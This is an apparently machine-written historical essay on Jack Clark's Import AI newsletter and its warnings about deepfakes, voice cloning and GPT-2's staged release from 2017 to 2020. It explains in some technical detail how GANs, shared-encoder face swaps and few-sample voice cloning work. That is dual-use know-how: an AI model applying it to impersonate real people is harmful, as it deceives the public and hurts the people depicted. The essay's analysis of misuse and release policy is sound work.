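# Import AI's warnings about deepfakes and synthetic media, 2017 to 2020

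## Import AI, its author and the technology of fake faces and voices

*Import AI* is a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence research. Jack Clark, then a technology journalist, sent out the first issue on 1 August 2016, and within weeks he had taken a job at OpenAI, the San Francisco AI laboratory. Between 2017 and 2020 the newsletter often returned to synthetic media, meaning images, audio, video or text that AI has made or altered. Clark treated advances in generated faces, cloned voices and faked video as early signs of how people would misuse AI more generally. Many such fakes are now called deepfakes, a term that originally meant face-swapped video and now covers AI-made or AI-altered media showing a person doing or saying something they did not. The systems that produced them differed in how they worked, whom they could imitate and how much that cost.

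### The newsletter and its author

Clark's first issue of *Import AI* was a short list of links with a few sentences of comment on each. The first item was about generative adversarial networks (GANs), the technique behind the photorealistic fake faces of the next few years. Clark quoted Yann LeCun, Facebook's director of AI research, who called them "the most interesting idea in the last 10 years in ML" (machine learning).

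By issue 66 of Clark's *Import AI*, from late 2017, items had grown to several paragraphs, with labelled remarks on matters such as cost. The issue closed with "Tech Tales", a short piece of science fiction followed by a list of the technologies that inspired it. That week's story, set in 2032, was about robots learning to deceive through games of hide-and-seek. By Clark's *Import AI 125*, of December 2018, most items had a summary of a paper and a note headed "Why it matters". Opinion appeared mainly in those notes, but the item on fake faces also had some in its summary. A guest, Matthew van der Merwe, wrote a separate policy section that Clark lightly edited. The newsletter is still published, and *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a biography from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, puts its readership at more than 100,000 a week. Clark describes its purpose as making a fast-moving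 technical world "legible" to many people.

Clark's degree, from the University of East Anglia, was in English literature and creative writing, and he went on to work as a reporter at The Register and Bloomberg, according to Lake (2026), in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*. His editor at Bloomberg told him that moving to OpenAI was a terrible idea, as Barr (2025) recalls in *An Employee Told Me He Was Quitting to Join OpenAI in 2016*. Clark announced the move in the fourth issue of *Import AI*, saying he would be Strategy and Communications Director, which "basically entails explaining AI to the world", and would keep writing the newsletter in his spare time. He later became OpenAI's policy director. He co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and became its head of public benefit in March 2026, in charge of the institute it set up to report on the effects of powerful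 AI.

For nearly all of the period, Clark worked for OpenAI, one of the laboratories in the field he reported on. He did not hide this. Issues 66 and 125 both carried a section of OpenAI news, and in the second he introduced a quotation from an OpenAI blog post with the words "we write". One press report, excerpted on Import AI's *About* page, described him as OpenAI's policy director speaking in a personal capacity. The two roles still overlapped, since he was also paid to explain AI to journalists, researchers and regulators. Readers had an author who was close to the research, but he was also an employee of one laboratory choosing which work, from his own and rival laboratories, deserved a warning.

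### Generative adversarial networks

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the GAN, a pair of competing neural networks, by comparing the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. The counterfeiters try to pass fake money, the police try to detect it, and competition improves both until nobody can tell the fakes from real notes. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into a sample such as an image. The discriminator, D, takes an image, x, and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image came from the collection of real images.

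One round of training goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of random lists and run them through the generator to get a batch of fakes.
2. Draw a batch of the same size from the real images.
3. Adjust the discriminator slightly so that its scores rise on the real images and fall on the fakes.
4. Draw fresh random lists, and adjust the generator slightly so that the discriminator's scores on the new fakes rise.

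The round then repeats many thousands of times. The fourth step works because both networks are differentiable, which means one can calculate how a small change in each of the generator's settings would change the discriminator's score, then move every setting in the direction that helps the generator. The generator never receives a real image as input. It learns only from this signal, passed back through the discriminator. Once training ends, the engineers usually throw the discriminator away.

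Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the contest as a single expression, which the discriminator's training pushes up and the generator's training pushes down:

min_G max_D E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, over real images in the first term and over random inputs in the second. The first term reaches its maximum of zero when the discriminator gives every real image a score of 1. The second reaches the same maximum when the discriminator gives every fake a score of 0, and it falls as the fakes improve.

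For any fixed generator there is a best possible discriminator. Take one particular image x, and let p_data(x) and p_g(x) be the densities of real images and of fakes there, that is, how thickly each kind clusters around that image. The discriminator's score y should then maximise p_data log y + p_g log(1 − y). Setting the derivative to zero gives

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

If the real density is 0.3 and the fake density is 0.1, the best score is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, because an image of that sort is real three times out of four, assuming equal numbers of real and fake images overall. If the densities are equal, the score is 0.5. A perfect generator makes them equal everywhere, so even the best discriminator can only guess. The whole expression then equals −log 4, and Goodfellow and colleagues proved that no generator can make it lower when facing the best discriminator for that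 generator.

The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its best response at every step, neither of which holds in real training. Early on, the fakes are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and the second term then gives the generator almost no useful signal. The 2014 paper proposed training the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same end point but gives a stronger signal at the start. The generator can also collapse, turning many different random inputs into the same output. These difficulties limited early GANs to small pictures.

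### From small pictures to photorealistic faces

Progressive growing made it possible to generate large images, which are harder to fake than small ones because the extra detail makes fakes easier for the discriminator to detect, and because fewer large images fit into a chip's memory at once. In *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017), Karras, Aila and colleagues, most of whom worked at the chipmaker NVIDIA, started both networks at 4 by 4 pixels, where there is little to learn beyond the rough layout of a face. They then added layers to both networks, doubling the resolution eight times to reach 1024 by 1024. They faded in each new layer by gradually raising its weight from 0 to 1, to avoid disrupting what the smaller network had already learned. The older layers kept training throughout.

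Most of the training therefore used small images, which need less computation. In one comparison, the progressive system processed about 6.4 million training images in 96 hours, and the researchers estimated that ordinary training would need about 520 hours to do the same. They also gave the discriminator a measure of how much the images in each batch differed, which discourages a generator from producing the same few faces.

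The team prepared 30,000 celebrity photographs at 1024 by 1024 pixels as training data. NVIDIA's *Generating Photorealistic Images of Fake Celebrities with Artificial Intelligence* gives the training time as 20 days on a single Tesla P100, a data-centre processor. A later revision of the paper gives four days on eight newer V100 chips. The researchers thought that there was still "a long way to true photorealism", but that convincing realism might be within reach for celebrity faces.

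*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN a year later, with a redesigned generator and the same discriminator design. In the older design, the random numbers entered at the generator's first layer. StyleGAN's generator instead starts from the same learned constant every time. A separate eight-layer network converts the random numbers into a second list, which the generator uses to derive a "style" for each of its layers. At each layer, the generator first rescales every feature map (a grid of numbers recording where some visual feature appears) to a mean of zero and a variance of one, then stretches and shifts it by amounts set by the style. The next layer's rescaling removes the effect of the previous style, so each style mostly controls detail at one scale.

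A StyleGAN user can transfer pose, face shape, general hairstyle and glasses from one face to another by copying the styles for the coarsest layers. The middle layers control smaller facial features and whether the eyes are open, and the finest layers mainly control the colour scheme and texture. StyleGAN also adds random noise at every layer, which determines details such as the placement of individual hairs and freckles without changing the face's identity.

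Karras, Laine and Aila collected 70,000 training faces from the photo site Flickr, more varied in age, ethnicity and accessories than the celebrity set. On these faces, the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, fell from 8.04 for the progressive system to 4.40 for the new one. About three quarters of that drop came from better tuning of the old design and the rest from the new design, so the gain in control was arguably more novel than the gain in image quality. Training took about a week on eight V100 chips, but few users would have to repeat it, since NVIDIA's researchers published trained networks for both systems, and these can produce a face in a single pass through the generator.

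As of 2026, diffusion models have replaced GANs in most leading image and video systems. They start from random noise and remove it step by step. *Face Deepfakes* (2025) lists them among the popular techniques for faking faces.

### Swapping one real face for another

StyleGAN generated faces of people who did not exist, which was useful for false profile pictures but not for putting a chosen person into a chosen scene. The first face-swap deepfakes did that, mostly without a GAN. The word "deepfake" comes from the Reddit user "deepfakes", whose name combined "deep learning" and "fake". The journalist Samantha Cole brought this user's face-swapped pornographic videos to wide notice in December 2017 (Cole (2017), in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here*).

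*The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (Mirsky and Lee, 2020) explains that the user's network was a pair of autoencoders. In an autoencoder, an encoder compresses an image into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the image from that code. Training reduces the difference between the original image and the rebuilt one, without using a discriminator.

To put person A's face on person B in a video, someone collects pictures of both faces and trains a single encoder on all of them, with one decoder that rebuilds only A's face and another that rebuilds only B's. Because both decoders work from the same encoder's output, that output comes to represent what the two sets of pictures have in common, such as expression, pose and lighting. Each decoder supplies the features of its own person. Passing each frame of B through the shared encoder and then through A's decoder produces A's face with B's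 expression and lighting. *MesoNet* (2018), a paper on detecting such videos, describes the last step, which is merging the new face back into the original frame.

This would fail with two separate encoders, because a smile in one code would not necessarily correspond to a smile in the other. The design also has to be trained again for every new pair of people, a practical limit that *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (2026) points out.

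The method spread despite this limit. By mid-January 2018, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*, Reddit users had packaged it in an easy-to-use application called FakeApp. *Celeb-DF* (2019), which introduced a collection of fake videos for testing detectors, called the shared-encoder method the "tool of choice" for making deepfakes in quantity. Some later tools added a GAN's discriminator to sharpen the result, so the two families overlap.

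Face swapping also differs from reenactment, which keeps a person's own face but makes it move like someone else's. *Cyber Vaccine for Deepfake Immunity* (2023) compares the person in such a video to a puppet. Face2Face, a 2016 system that Clark mentioned in his fourth issue, performs reenactment.

### Cloning a voice

Voice cloning means training a system on recordings of a person so that it can speak in their voice. Earlier neural speech systems needed about 20 hours of recordings to learn a single speaker. *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the Chinese company Baidu, cut this to a few short samples by separating what all speakers share from what is specific to each.

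Their speech model takes the text to be spoken and a speaker embedding, a list of at most a few hundred numbers that captures traits such as pitch, pace and accent. They trained the model on 820 hours of speech from 2,484 people, adjusting both the model and each person's embedding until the generated audio matched the recordings. Most of what the model learns, including how letters turn into sounds, applies to every voice, so adding a new one requires little more than a new embedding. The model can then read any text in that voice.

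Arık and colleagues tried two ways to reproduce a new voice. In speaker adaptation, they trained the speech model further on the new person's samples, changing either the embedding alone or the whole model. In speaker encoding, they built a second network, the encoder, to estimate the embedding directly from audio. When they trained both networks together from scratch, the encoder's estimates drifted towards an average voice, so they trained the speech model first and then trained the encoder to predict the embeddings the speech model had produced.

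| Method | What it needs from the speaker | Time to clone | Numbers stored per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt the embedding only | Recordings and transcripts | About 8 hours | 128 |
| Adapt the whole model | Recordings and transcripts | 0.5 to 5 minutes | About 25 million |
| Speaker encoder | Recordings only | 1.5 to 3.5 seconds | 512 |

Adaptation sounded slightly more natural and closer to the original speaker. The encoder was far quicker and could work from any recording without a transcript. Both methods improved with more samples. Clark reported in *Import AI 377* that Microsoft's later system VALL-E 2 needed only a three-second recording.

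## What the newsletter warned of, issue by issue

Clark began warning about faked voices and faces in May 2017, seven months before the word "deepfake" reached the press. His warnings appear in short items, each about one or two systems. Most describe what a system could do and predict how people would misuse it, often with a hedge. The headings tended to be more alarming than the text below them.

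### Voices and faces, May 2017 to February 2018

In *Import AI Newsletter 40*, Clark described Lyrebird, a startup from the University of Montreal, and cited its website's claim that it could imitate a person's voice from as little as a minute of recordings. Lyrebird demonstrated this with synthetic speeches by Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Clark predicted, without giving a date, that someone would combine a cloned voice with pix2pix, a GAN that converts one kind of image into another, to turn any politician into a "meat puppet". Nobody had yet shown this combination. "Propaganda will never be the same," he wrote. His only caveat was that it would need a "(stable)" version of pix2pix, as GANs of the time often failed in training.

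Five months later, Clark gave his item on faces generated by NVIDIA's progressively grown GANs the subheading "The Fake Photo News Tidalwave Cometh". He wrote that some of the examples looked indistinguishable from photographs at first sight, but noted that NVIDIA had picked the best ones. He called it "certain" that bad actors would use GANs to make images for fake news, such as a world leader in a compromising situation or a government building on fire. He called it only "possible" that a new era of fake news would follow.

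Clark admitted in the same item that such pictures were still "relatively difficult" to make, because they would need large collections of training images and perhaps methods such as CycleGAN, which learns to convert one type of image into another without matched pairs. He added that 20 days of training would be "punishingly expensive" on rented computers. He was right about the difficulty, since NVIDIA's system could not depict a chosen politician. His point about cost was weaker because it applied only to whoever trained the network first, and he ended the item with a link to the code. He did not mention face swapping, which Samantha Cole first reported about six weeks later.

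Clark returned to synthetic voices at the end of 2017, in *Import AI #74*, under the heading "Goodbye, trustworthy phone calls, hello Tacotron 2". Tacotron 2 was a Google system that read text aloud. Listeners gave its speech an average score of 4.53, against 4.58 for professional recordings, and Clark had trouble telling the two apart. He reported that people still slightly preferred the human recordings in side-by-side comparisons, and that the system handled unusual words poorly. He wrote that the next step would be to retrain such a system to match a particular speaker from a small amount of audio.

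Baidu's voice cloning paper, which took that step, came out two months later. The best versions needed a hundred samples of a voice and still sounded "like a troll speaking from the bottom of a well", Clark wrote in *Import AI #83*. He nevertheless described an attack in which a malicious actor records a person speaking near a compromised device, then trains a speech system on the recording to say things the person never said. Ordinary people would then have to worry about faked recordings, as intelligence agencies already did. He thought real problems were still "a few more compute turns" away, "but they're coming".

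This is one of the most careful forecasts in the series because Clark described the victim and the method and said how far the technology fell short. Google had shown near-human-quality speech, and Baidu had shown voice cloning from limited recordings, but neither had combined the two. Microsoft's VALL-E 2 later did, and Clark reported that its developers claimed "human parity" and were not releasing it.

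### Video, and papers that ignored misuse

By June 2018 Clark was objecting to how researchers presented their work as well as to what others might do with it. He was responding to *Deep Video Portraits*, a paper on reenactment by American and European researchers. Their system let an actor control the head position, expression and eye movements of another person in a video. In *Import AI #97*, under the heading "Why all footage of all politicians is about to become suspect", Clark found that it needed less data than the older Face2Face, produced more faithful video and removed some of the visual flaws that gave fakes away.

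Clark accepted that the technique would help people working in media and computer graphics. He forecast that states, fringe groups and extremists would also use it to spread false material, and that this would reduce trust in what people see online. He thought controlling the spread of such technology would be extremely difficult, doubted that it was practical, and warned that it might hold back useful research.

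On the remaining issue, disclosure, Clark's criticism was specific. The researchers had demonstrated their system by transferring Obama's expressions onto Vladimir Putin and Ronald Reagan, but their section on applications kept to technical matters and uses such as visual dubbing, which matches an actor's mouth to a translated soundtrack. Clark called this "an astonishing absence of consideration". The complaint is hard to dismiss because the choice of faces shows that the researchers had at least seen that politicians make striking subjects.

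A week later Clark made the same complaint about a paper on a drone system built to detect violence in crowds. The paper did not discuss how a government might use the system to repress people. He compared this omission with the one in *Deep Video Portraits* and asked researchers to address such questions in their papers instead of waiting for public criticism.

In December 2018, Clark cited StyleGAN as another example, judging that neural networks could now make single images good enough to fool most people. He compared its faces with the smeared, black-and-white ones in the original GAN paper from about four years earlier. The contrast is real, but he cited no test of whether people could tell the fakes from photographs. He welcomed the paper's short discussion of bias in the training images but called the lack of any discussion of policy "a missed opportunity".

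Clark wrote in the heading of his own item that "fake image news is getting closer", but he also didn't describe who would use the faces or what a government should do about them. He wondered how long it would take to generate coherent video over long periods, but made no forecast. He closed by noting that NVIDIA planned to release the code, some trained networks and the collection of faces "soon".

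### From face swaps to campaign videos, 2019 and 2020

In written testimony to the House Intelligence Committee in June 2019, Clark (2019) argued that it was becoming "cheaper and easier" to create fake media. Two months later, in *Import AI 161*, he wrote about a new example, a GAN called FSGAN built by researchers at Bar-Ilan University and the Open University of Israel. Unlike the face-swap tools of 2017, FSGAN could swap faces it had never trained on. In the researchers' tests, it produced more realistic images than either an older face-swap program or Face2Face. Clark applied the phrase "fast, cheap, and out of control" to it, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks had used about the future of robots.

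Unlike *Deep Video Portraits*, *FSGAN* discussed misuse. It argued for publishing such systems so that others could build detectors and lawmakers would have to set clear policies. Clark agreed about the detectors but doubted that publication would lead to clear policies. Without a plan to talk to policymakers, he wrote, it would probably just leave them surprised by what the technology could do. In 2018 he had asked researchers to consider the consequences in their papers, and now he wanted them to take the issue to policymakers as well. This follows from his reasoning, since a paragraph in a technical paper does not reach a legislator, but it asked far more of researchers.

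The next month, *Import AI 165* covered a company that had put 100,000 StyleGAN portraits online for free. The company had made them from more than 29,000 photographs of 69 models, taken in its own studio over two years. Clark praised it for getting the models' consent to this use, which he called "encouraging and unusual". But he expected generated pictures to disrupt creative industries, starting with stock photography, and as a former journalist he was not "thrilled" about what that would do to the pay of photographers, writers and editors. He also wondered when one of the hundred most popular websites would consist mostly of generated material.

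In the September 2019 item on free portraits of people who do not exist, Clark discussed photographers' wages but did not mention deception. The omission is surprising because such portraits are useful to anyone setting up false accounts. In 2017 he had hedged his warning about NVIDIA's faces by pointing to the cost, which no longer applied to users of the free portraits.

Clark (2019) raised the concern about deception again in October 2019, in an *Import AI 170* item on a competition to build deepfake detectors. He called deepfakes "everyone's problem" because they threatened people's ability to trust what they saw online. The title of *Import AI 198*, published in May 2020, included the phrase "open source Deepfakes".

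In August, Clark (2020) reported in *Import AI 210* that participants in a workshop organised by University College London had ranked audio and video impersonation as the greatest threat among 20 possible AI-related crimes. The 31 participants, from government, universities and companies, had met for two days in early 2019. Their ranking supports Clark's sense of priorities, although it reflects the opinions of a small group rather than data on actual crimes.

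By October 2020, Clark could write about political deepfakes that people had released. Phil Ehr, a candidate for the US House of Representatives in Florida, had made an advertisement in which a synthetic version of Congressman Matt Gaetz criticised the QAnon conspiracy movement, praised Obama and said he was voting for Joe Biden. Ehr then told viewers that the video was fake and asked them to imagine what Putin was doing with the same technology. In *Import AI 217*, Clark called the advertisement "the opposite of helpful" and argued that it added misinformation to public debate and lowered trust in media. He quoted Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, as saying that Democrats should not "normalize manipulated media".

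The same issue also covers Change the Ref, a campaign group that had digitally recreated a victim of the Parkland school shooting to urge people to vote. Clark found this "very dubious" for many of the same reasons and took it as a sign of how quickly the technology was spreading. He doesn't hedge in either item and forecasts little, because the events had already happened.

Ehr's advertisement was awkward for Clark because both men were warning the public that hostile states would use synthetic video, and Ehr made one to illustrate the warning. Clark's objection is still consistent, because if the main harm of deepfakes is that people stop trusting recordings, a fake made as a warning also does some of that harm, even when its maker admits to it at the end.

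### The argument the items share

Together, the items form an argument in five steps. Synthetic media keeps improving, and making it takes less and less money and data. Researchers publish the code, so anyone can use it. Some people will therefore misuse it, and researchers should acknowledge this when they publish. The table shows where each step appears.

| Issue | Quality | Cost or data | Public release | Misuse | Demand on researchers |
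|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, May 2017 | Convincing voice | One minute of audio | None mentioned | Propaganda | None |
| 66, October 2017 | Some faces pass as photographs | 20 days on one chip | Code linked | Fake news images | None |
| 83, February 2018 (Baidu item) | Poor but improving | A hundred samples for the best results | None mentioned | Faked speech | None |
| 97, June 2018 | Better than Face2Face | Less data than before | None mentioned | States and extremists | Discuss politics in the paper |
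| 125, December 2018 | Fools most people | None mentioned | Code promised | In the heading only | Discuss policy in the paper |
| 161, August 2019 (FSGAN item) | Better than older swaps | No training for each pair | Researchers favour it | Doubt about what is true | Plan how to reach policymakers |
| 165, September 2019 | None mentioned | Free to users | Images free | None | None, but praise for consent |
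| 217, October 2020 | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | Two campaign videos | None |

Only the FSGAN item has an entry in every column, so Clark took more than two years to assemble the full argument. Its first two steps rest on good evidence, including published measurements and examples that readers could see or hear. The step from public code to misuse is a reasonable inference, because publication removes the main obstacle for anyone who lacks the skill to build such a system. But the argument does not show how much misuse would follow, or whether a forger would prefer a neural network to ordinary editing software.

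In *Import AI #99* (June 2018), Clark covered DeepPhish, a system that learns from successful fraudulent web addresses and writes new ones. The researchers reported that in their own simulated attack, DeepPhish raised the share of such addresses getting past automated filters from 0.69 per cent to 20.90 per cent. This was firmer evidence than Clark had for fake faces or voices, because it measured the advantage that AI gave an attacker. He had no comparable figure for how many viewers a fake would deceive, for example.

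The forecasts, such as "They're coming," are also hard to score because none has a date or a probability. In *Import AI #76*, Clark praised the policy researcher Miles Brundage for grading his own 2017 predictions about AI, and noted that even carefully worded ones had turned out to be open to interpretation.

### What the newsletter left out

Clark reported some advances in GANs without treating them as warnings. In the issue that introduced "meat puppets", he called the use of GANs for translation "an encouraging sign". In early 2018 he covered GANs that generated maps of imaginary cities and, at Amazon, imaginary customer orders, which he presented as useful for managing stock. Another system let people steer a GAN towards a picture they had in mind. Users rated their success at 3.8 out of 5 for shoes and 2.2 for faces. Clark suggested that people are better at noticing flaws in faces,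 but he did not discuss what would happen when the faces improved.

In April 2018 Clark described GANs that designed levels for the video games *Super Mario* and *Doom*. The *Doom* system had trained on more than 9,000 existing levels. He commented that companies might one day sell "infinite games". These items suggest that he worried about realistic imitations of people and events rather than all synthetic media. But the item on 100,000 free faces does not fit that pattern, so reading only his warnings makes his views seem more consistent than they were.

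A more serious gap is that issues 73 to 83 have no item on the first widespread misuse of the technology. Reddit users were sharing face-swapped pornography from December 2017, and Reddit banned their forum in February 2018. The eleven issues cover that whole period.

The newsletter's focus on research explains part of this, since the face-swap method came from an anonymous user and had no paper to summarise. But Clark often went beyond research. In the same weeks he wrote about a Justin Timberlake music video, speeches at the Davos summit and a trade union's campaign against delivery drones. He was also thinking about harm, as shown by a long complaint in Issue 80 about Facebook's body-tracking system DensePose.

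Issue 82, which came out soon after Reddit's ban, has an item on a collection of 2.9 million anime drawings, of which 8.7 per cent, or roughly 250,000, were sexually explicit. Clark feared that these would lead to "grubby AI experiments" that would "further alienate people from the AI community". He was worried about the reputation of AI researchers, while people whose faces appeared in fake pornography were already being harmed more directly.

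The episode also conflicts with Clark's suggestion a week earlier, in issue 81, that organisations with very large computers would discover dangerous uses of AI first. They could then warn everyone else before the same things became possible "on a laptop in a garage somewhere". But hobbyists were already swapping faces with a free application, and the warning came from a journalist.

In June 2018, Clark included the pornographic Reddit videos in a timeline of "dubious things" that people had made with AI. The other two entries were Lyrebird's launch and a fake Trump speech circulated by a Belgian socialist party. Lyrebird's recordings were a product demonstration, and the party said it wanted to start a debate and had not meant to trick anyone. The pornography was therefore the only clear case of abuse on the list. Clark gave it two sentences, and the article that followed was about footage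 of politicians.

In August 2019 Clark credited Cole's "pioneering reporting" with helping to make deepfakes widely known. The item was about Jordan Peterson, a Canadian psychologist worried about fake recordings of his own voice. Clark did not mention that Cole had been reporting on pornography.

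## What Clark wanted done, and the dispute over withholding models

### Questions for the laboratories

Several months before *Deep Video Portraits*, Clark had objected to a paper that ignored misuse. In February 2018, in *Import AI* #80, he wrote about DensePose, Facebook researchers' system for fitting a detailed three-dimensional surface to every person in an ordinary photograph or video. It could process 20 to 26 small frames a second on a single consumer graphics card. Facebook also planned to publish its training data, 50,000 images marked with 5 million points.

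The researchers suggested uses in graphics and augmented reality. Clark pointed out a use the paper did not discuss: the same system could help someone watch a crowd and flag movements that looked like the start of a protest. He asked whether Facebook had talked about this internally, and whether it kept an "information hazard" handbook for such releases. He did not ask the company to withhold anything. He wanted laboratories to deal with these hazards in public, and wrote that "organizations like OpenAI" had to get better at it too.

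### The Malicious Use report

The same month, Clark and 25 co-authors published a much longer treatment of the problem, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). They drew on an Oxford workshop from the previous year and considered deliberate misuse of technology that existed or was plausible within five years. They illustrated the pace of progress with four generated faces from GAN papers of 2014 to 2017, the first crude and the last close to a photograph. They called such developments "early indicators of the potential of AI" because the techniques behind them were general enough to use elsewhere.

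Clark made this inference in the newsletter, but the co-authors cautioned that researchers often study a task because it is tractable, so rapid progress on popular tasks is less significant than it looks. Much of robotics, for example, had changed far less over the same decade.

On political security, Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make it easier to produce convincing fake videos of politicians. They thought recording and authentication still had an edge over forgery, but that this might not last. If it didn't, people could dismiss genuine recordings as fakes, an advantage other writers soon called the liar's dividend. They also argued that automated accounts could do damage without persuading anyone, because a general loss of trust would help authoritarian governments and groups that thrive in low-trust societies.

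The report covered the face-swapped pornography on Reddit, which the newsletter did not cover in those weeks. It said that bans by Reddit and other sites had probably slowed the spread of the tools, at least among less sophisticated users. It treated the videos as an early sign that people would stop believing what they see, but did not discuss the harm to the women whose faces appeared in them.

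The report's four main recommendations were that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, that researchers consider misuse when choosing and presenting their work, that the field borrow practices from areas such as computer security, and that more kinds of people join the discussion. Its discussion of openness was more contentious, since researchers in the field normally published their methods and often their code. Brundage and colleagues asked whether machine-learning researchers should sometimes delay or withhold results, as security researchers do until a company has fixed a flaw.

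Brundage and colleagues suggested several arrangements for further study. Researchers could assess the risks of some papers before publishing them, or share certain results only with organisations that met security and ethical standards. Companies could also let customers use a system without revealing its technical details. Brundage and colleagues warned that a company might cite misuse to justify secrecy that served its commercial interests, and asked anyone restricting a release to give their reasons publicly. They also doubted that limiting the spread of code would be enough, because well-funded attackers could steal it.

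When Clark announced the report in *Import AI* #83, he was blunter about regulation. He called AI "omni-use", meaning that it has too many uses to sort into civilian and military, or good and bad. He therefore considered regulating it to stop misuse "(mostly) a non-starter", and instead proposed new forms of governance, community norms and standards for sharing information. He thought releasing everything openly was "somewhat acceptable today" but probably would not stay that way.

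His argument is stronger against rules on the underlying technology than against rules on particular uses. A law against impersonating a candidate, for example, does not require anyone to decide whether face generators are good or bad. Relying on norms also leaves most decisions to researchers and their employers, including OpenAI.

### GPT-2 and staged release

A year later, OpenAI tried out a norm of its own with its language model GPT-2. It released a version about a twelfth of the size and withheld the full model, along with the training data and training code. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts in training, and had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening passage, it could continue in a similar style for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which Clark and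 Brundage wrote with five colleagues, listed misleading news articles, online impersonation and automated spam among the possible misuses.

OpenAI found that the full model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, did poorly on technical ones, and sometimes described fires burning under water.

In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, it introduced the term "staged release" for publishing smaller versions of a model first and larger ones later while watching for misuse. When Clark testified the next month, he presented the February and May releases as two steps of one strategy, which makes the plan sound more settled than the original announcement did.

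| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a model agreement for sharing with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text |

OpenAI's early posts gave slightly lower counts for the first three models. It also gave selected partners access to the larger models alongside the public releases. By August, it had named four: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin.

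The Cornell researchers tested whether people believed GPT-2's articles. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group judged them credible, compared with 83 per cent for *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the samples to imitate a propagandist, so the result reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist material and showed that it could produce propaganda for white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism.

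Neither experiment showed that anyone was doing this outside a laboratory. In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although it had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing. This is only weak evidence that the model was safe to release, because the full version had not yet been public and any machine-written text that people failed to recognise would not have been counted.

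Detection was difficult. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the text generated by its full model, which the company considered too low a rate to rely on alone. In August it had estimated that a working system would probably need 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accuracy. If 10,000 of a million articles were machine-written, a detector that was right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds would catch 9,500 of them. It would also flag 49,500 human-written articles, so only about one flag in six would be correct. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, about nine in ten flags would be correct.

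In Cornell's later tests, the full model's text received a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August model and 6.07 for the May one. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. This reasoning depends on having already released the August model, and small increases across several releases can add up to a large one.

By November, other groups had released larger language models. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan in order to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". So in those last months, the delay did more to test a release procedure than to limit access to the capability.

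### The critics' case

Many academic researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention. "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues", a post reproduced by Zeus News, mocked OpenAI's "puffy press release". In a tweet quoted by The Next Web, the researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen the large model before the announcement, while no researchers he knew of had. This is hard to defend, because researchers could have tested OpenAI's claims about misuse and most journalists could not. OpenAI also claimed record scores on several language tests, which outsiders could not check directly without the full model.

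Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, rejected the claim that GPT-2 was nothing special. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) accepted that it was mainly a larger version of an earlier model, but said that every layperson he had spoken to was stunned by it. His doubts about withholding the model concerned who would be unable to use it.

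Howard estimated that renting the processors to copy GPT-2 would cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. OpenAI had trained GPT-2's predecessor on eight graphics processors for a month, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed that it would need 80 processors for the same time. A group willing to wait ten months could buy eight processors and do it for about $20,000.

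Howard thought the most likely serious attacker was a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign, and such a government could easily afford this. Small organisations that wanted to study or counter the campaign often could not. But he expected a copy to take at least a couple of months, which would give people time to prepare. He compared releasing a model without warning to a "zero-day" attack in computer security, which exploits a flaw before anyone can fix it. He ended undecided: "Frankly, I don't know."

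Events supported his view of the cost. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate of Brown University who released one public version, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019).

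The most developed argument for release came from researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) introduced Grover, a system that wrote and detected fake news articles. In the main test, the detectors could learn from 5,000 Grover articles and unlimited real news. The best generators were also the best detectors, so withholding a generator could deprive defenders of their best tool.

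Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student on the team, argued for sharing the model in *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient. He reported that Grover distinguished its own articles from human ones with 92 to 97 per cent accuracy, depending on the assumptions about the attacker, and recognised 96 per cent of GPT-2's articles without having trained on them. He thought neither model could yet write long articles well enough, or stay sufficiently on message, to do much damage without extensive human help. The largest Grover had cost $35,000 to train, so a serious attacker would simply build a bigger model.

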